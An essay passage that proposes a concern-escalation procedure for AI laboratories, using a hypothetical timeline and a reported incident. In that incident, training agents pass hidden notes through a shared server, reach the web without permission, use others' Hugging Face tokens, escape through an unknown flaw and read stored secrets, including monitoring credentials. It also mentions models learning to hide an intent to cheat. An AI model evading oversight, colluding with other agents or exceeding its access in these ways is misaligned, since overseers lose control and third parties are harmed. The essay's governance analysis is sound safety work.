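- 2.00 pm: Ines, a researcher reading the records of a training job, finds a note that an agent has left on the server, asking other agents for a file. The job has also fetched a web page, although it should have no internet access.
- 2.15 pm: She files a concern in the most urgent category. "Agents are using the software server to write to each other and reach the web. I have seen one note and one web request. I don't know how many jobs share the server. Please stop them until we do."
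- 2.25 pm: The duty manager accepts the concern. An agent on the internet is a defined trigger, so the manager stops Ines's job without asking its leader.
- 2.45 pm: Many teams use the server, so the duty manager asks the head of research infrastructure to take over as owner, and she agrees.
- 4.00 pm: Her staff search the server and find more notes (the first real one dates from 12 May). They stop the other jobs involved.
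- 5.00 pm: A list of the outside addresses that agents contacted includes Hugging Face. The company tells Hugging Face which of its users' tokens the agents have been using (there were six).
- 6.00 pm: The owner answers Ines, 15 minutes before the deadline. Her team will cut the server off from the internet tonight, but will need until Friday to stop agents from writing to it.
- 7.30 pm: The head of research wants the jobs back, because a release depends on them. The chief executive signs a risk acceptance that lets them restart once the server is offline. It lasts until Friday evening. Someone must search for new notes every four hours, and a single new note will end it.
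- 3.30 am on Wednesday: The search finds a new note, and the night shift stops the jobs. Nobody has to wake the chief executive to ask for permission.

The concern would then stay on the board's list in Ines's own words until someone showed that agents could no longer use the server this way. On 27 June, the on-call staff who recognised the message board could have looked it up and found a standing instruction to stop the job. The leaders who responded to the outage on 5 July would also have known about it.

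Stopping the jobs in May might still not have protected Hugging Face. In July the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which they might have found anyway. But stopping the jobs might have changed what the model learnt. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had been in training while the earlier board and the internet access were available. However, OpenAI believes that the habit of unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together, in which case it could have developed without the board.

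The procedure could also have failed at 2 pm. Ines might have seen another agent cheating and made a note to fix it in the next version, which may be what the real team did. A list of triggers helps because she only has to decide whether an agent has reached the internet, not whether that is dangerous. She could still have been wrong, since some of OpenAI's training jobs did have permission to fetch web pages, but the mistake would have delayed her training job by perhaps an hour.

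### Where the comparison with breaches breaks down

At Equifax, anyone who found the dispute portal could have confirmed whether it was vulnerable by checking its version of Struts. A danger from a model is much harder to demonstrate. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the July attack, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Two employees watching that run could have defended opposite conclusions, depending on whether they counted incidents or graded them by severity. A concern about a model should therefore include a test that could prove it wrong, and the owner should provide the computing power to run the test.

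Equifax had a patch to install, but an AI laboratory may have no fix for its problem. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm during research. An attempted fix can also hide the problem. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising a model for writing down its intention to cheat could teach it to cheat without stating that intention. Often the owner can only restrict what the model may reach, watch it more closely or stop using it. If the owner accepts the risk, that acceptance should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the model gets new tools or wider access.

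Secrecy can also make it harder to raise a concern. Equifax could tell 400 people about the Struts flaw because it was already public. At a laboratory, an engineer may not be allowed to tell the person best placed to help that a certain model exists. Clearing a few people for every project in advance, including someone from security and at least one director, could reduce this problem. Outsiders working inside the company could also help. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first resident assessors, under protocols for talking with employees and resolving disputes. After three dismissals over contacts with outsiders, staff will want to know exactly what they may tell these assessors.

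AI models, unlike unpatched servers, may be able to read the warnings about them. Once OpenAI's staff start using a new model, it can reach the company's Slack messages and source code, according to 日本時事新聞. On 19 July the escaped agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A list of open concerns shows where the controls on a model are weak, so the laboratory should keep the list on a system that no model can reach.

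Competition can also give AI laboratories a public-safety argument for overriding warnings. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Microsoft worried about losing customers to Okta, but hardly anyone there could have claimed that ignoring Harris made the public safer. An executive at an AI laboratory can argue that ignoring a warning does so, because a less careful rival would otherwise develop more capable AI first. The argument may be sincere and occasionally right, but it would justify overriding almost any warning, and nobody inside the company can check it. A risk acceptance can at least make the argument specific by stating how many days the precaution would delay the work. It seems very unlikely that turning on a monitor or running one last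 test would determine which laboratory comes first.

OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on thresholds that none may cross without first showing that its safeguards work. Such an agreement would weaken the argument that competition prevents a laboratory from pausing, but OpenAI has not settled where the first threshold should be or what a laboratory would have to show to cross it.

### Overload, leaks and needless stops

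A large laboratory should be able to meet these deadlines without overwhelming its managers. If 1,000 technical staff each filed one ordinary concern a year, and each concern took two hours to answer, the work would total 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. The NRC gets only about ten formal objections a year, so the real number of concerns might be far lower. An employee who uses an AI model to write fifty polished concerns in an afternoon would be harder to handle. The duty manager could ask that person to rank them, then apply the deadlines only to the top few. Owners should also be able to merge duplicates, as long as every author gets the answer.

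The board's list should include only concerns in the two more urgent categories and any that have missed a deadline. If it runs to 300 items, directors will stop reading it, and someone will start summarising it for them. Because this limit would give managers a reason to push concerns into the least urgent category, a member of the safety committee should read a random sample from that category each month.

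Leaks are a more serious worry, because a file of unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to a spy, a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer. The laboratory can keep the technical details in a separate file for the few people fixing the problem, since a director needs to know that agents can get onto the internet but not how they do it. Unwritten concerns can also leak, since employees who get no answer inside the laboratory may talk to a journalist. Lawyers may still prefer that nobody write any of this down, and the procedure gives them more reason to, because a director who has read a concern cannot later deny knowing about it. A laboratory that wants warnings to reach its board has to accept that legal risk.

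Someone with the authority to stop a job could misuse it to delay a rival team's project or to press a general objection to AI. Limiting stops to defined triggers makes this difficult, because the person has to point to an event that others can check. Each stop should also end after a day unless a second person, who works on neither that project nor one competing with it for resources, agrees to extend it. Staff who stop a job in good faith and turn out to be wrong should face no penalty, because otherwise they will wait until they are certain before stopping one.

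Honest mistakes will probably be more common than misuse, but a laboratory can tolerate them. Fifty needless stops a year, at four hours each, would interrupt individual jobs for a total of 200 hours, or just over eight days. By comparison, OpenAI's pause after the September incident lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of all its most capable models. If a year passes without a needless stop, staff may be too nervous to use their authority, and the laboratory could run a surprise drill to find out.
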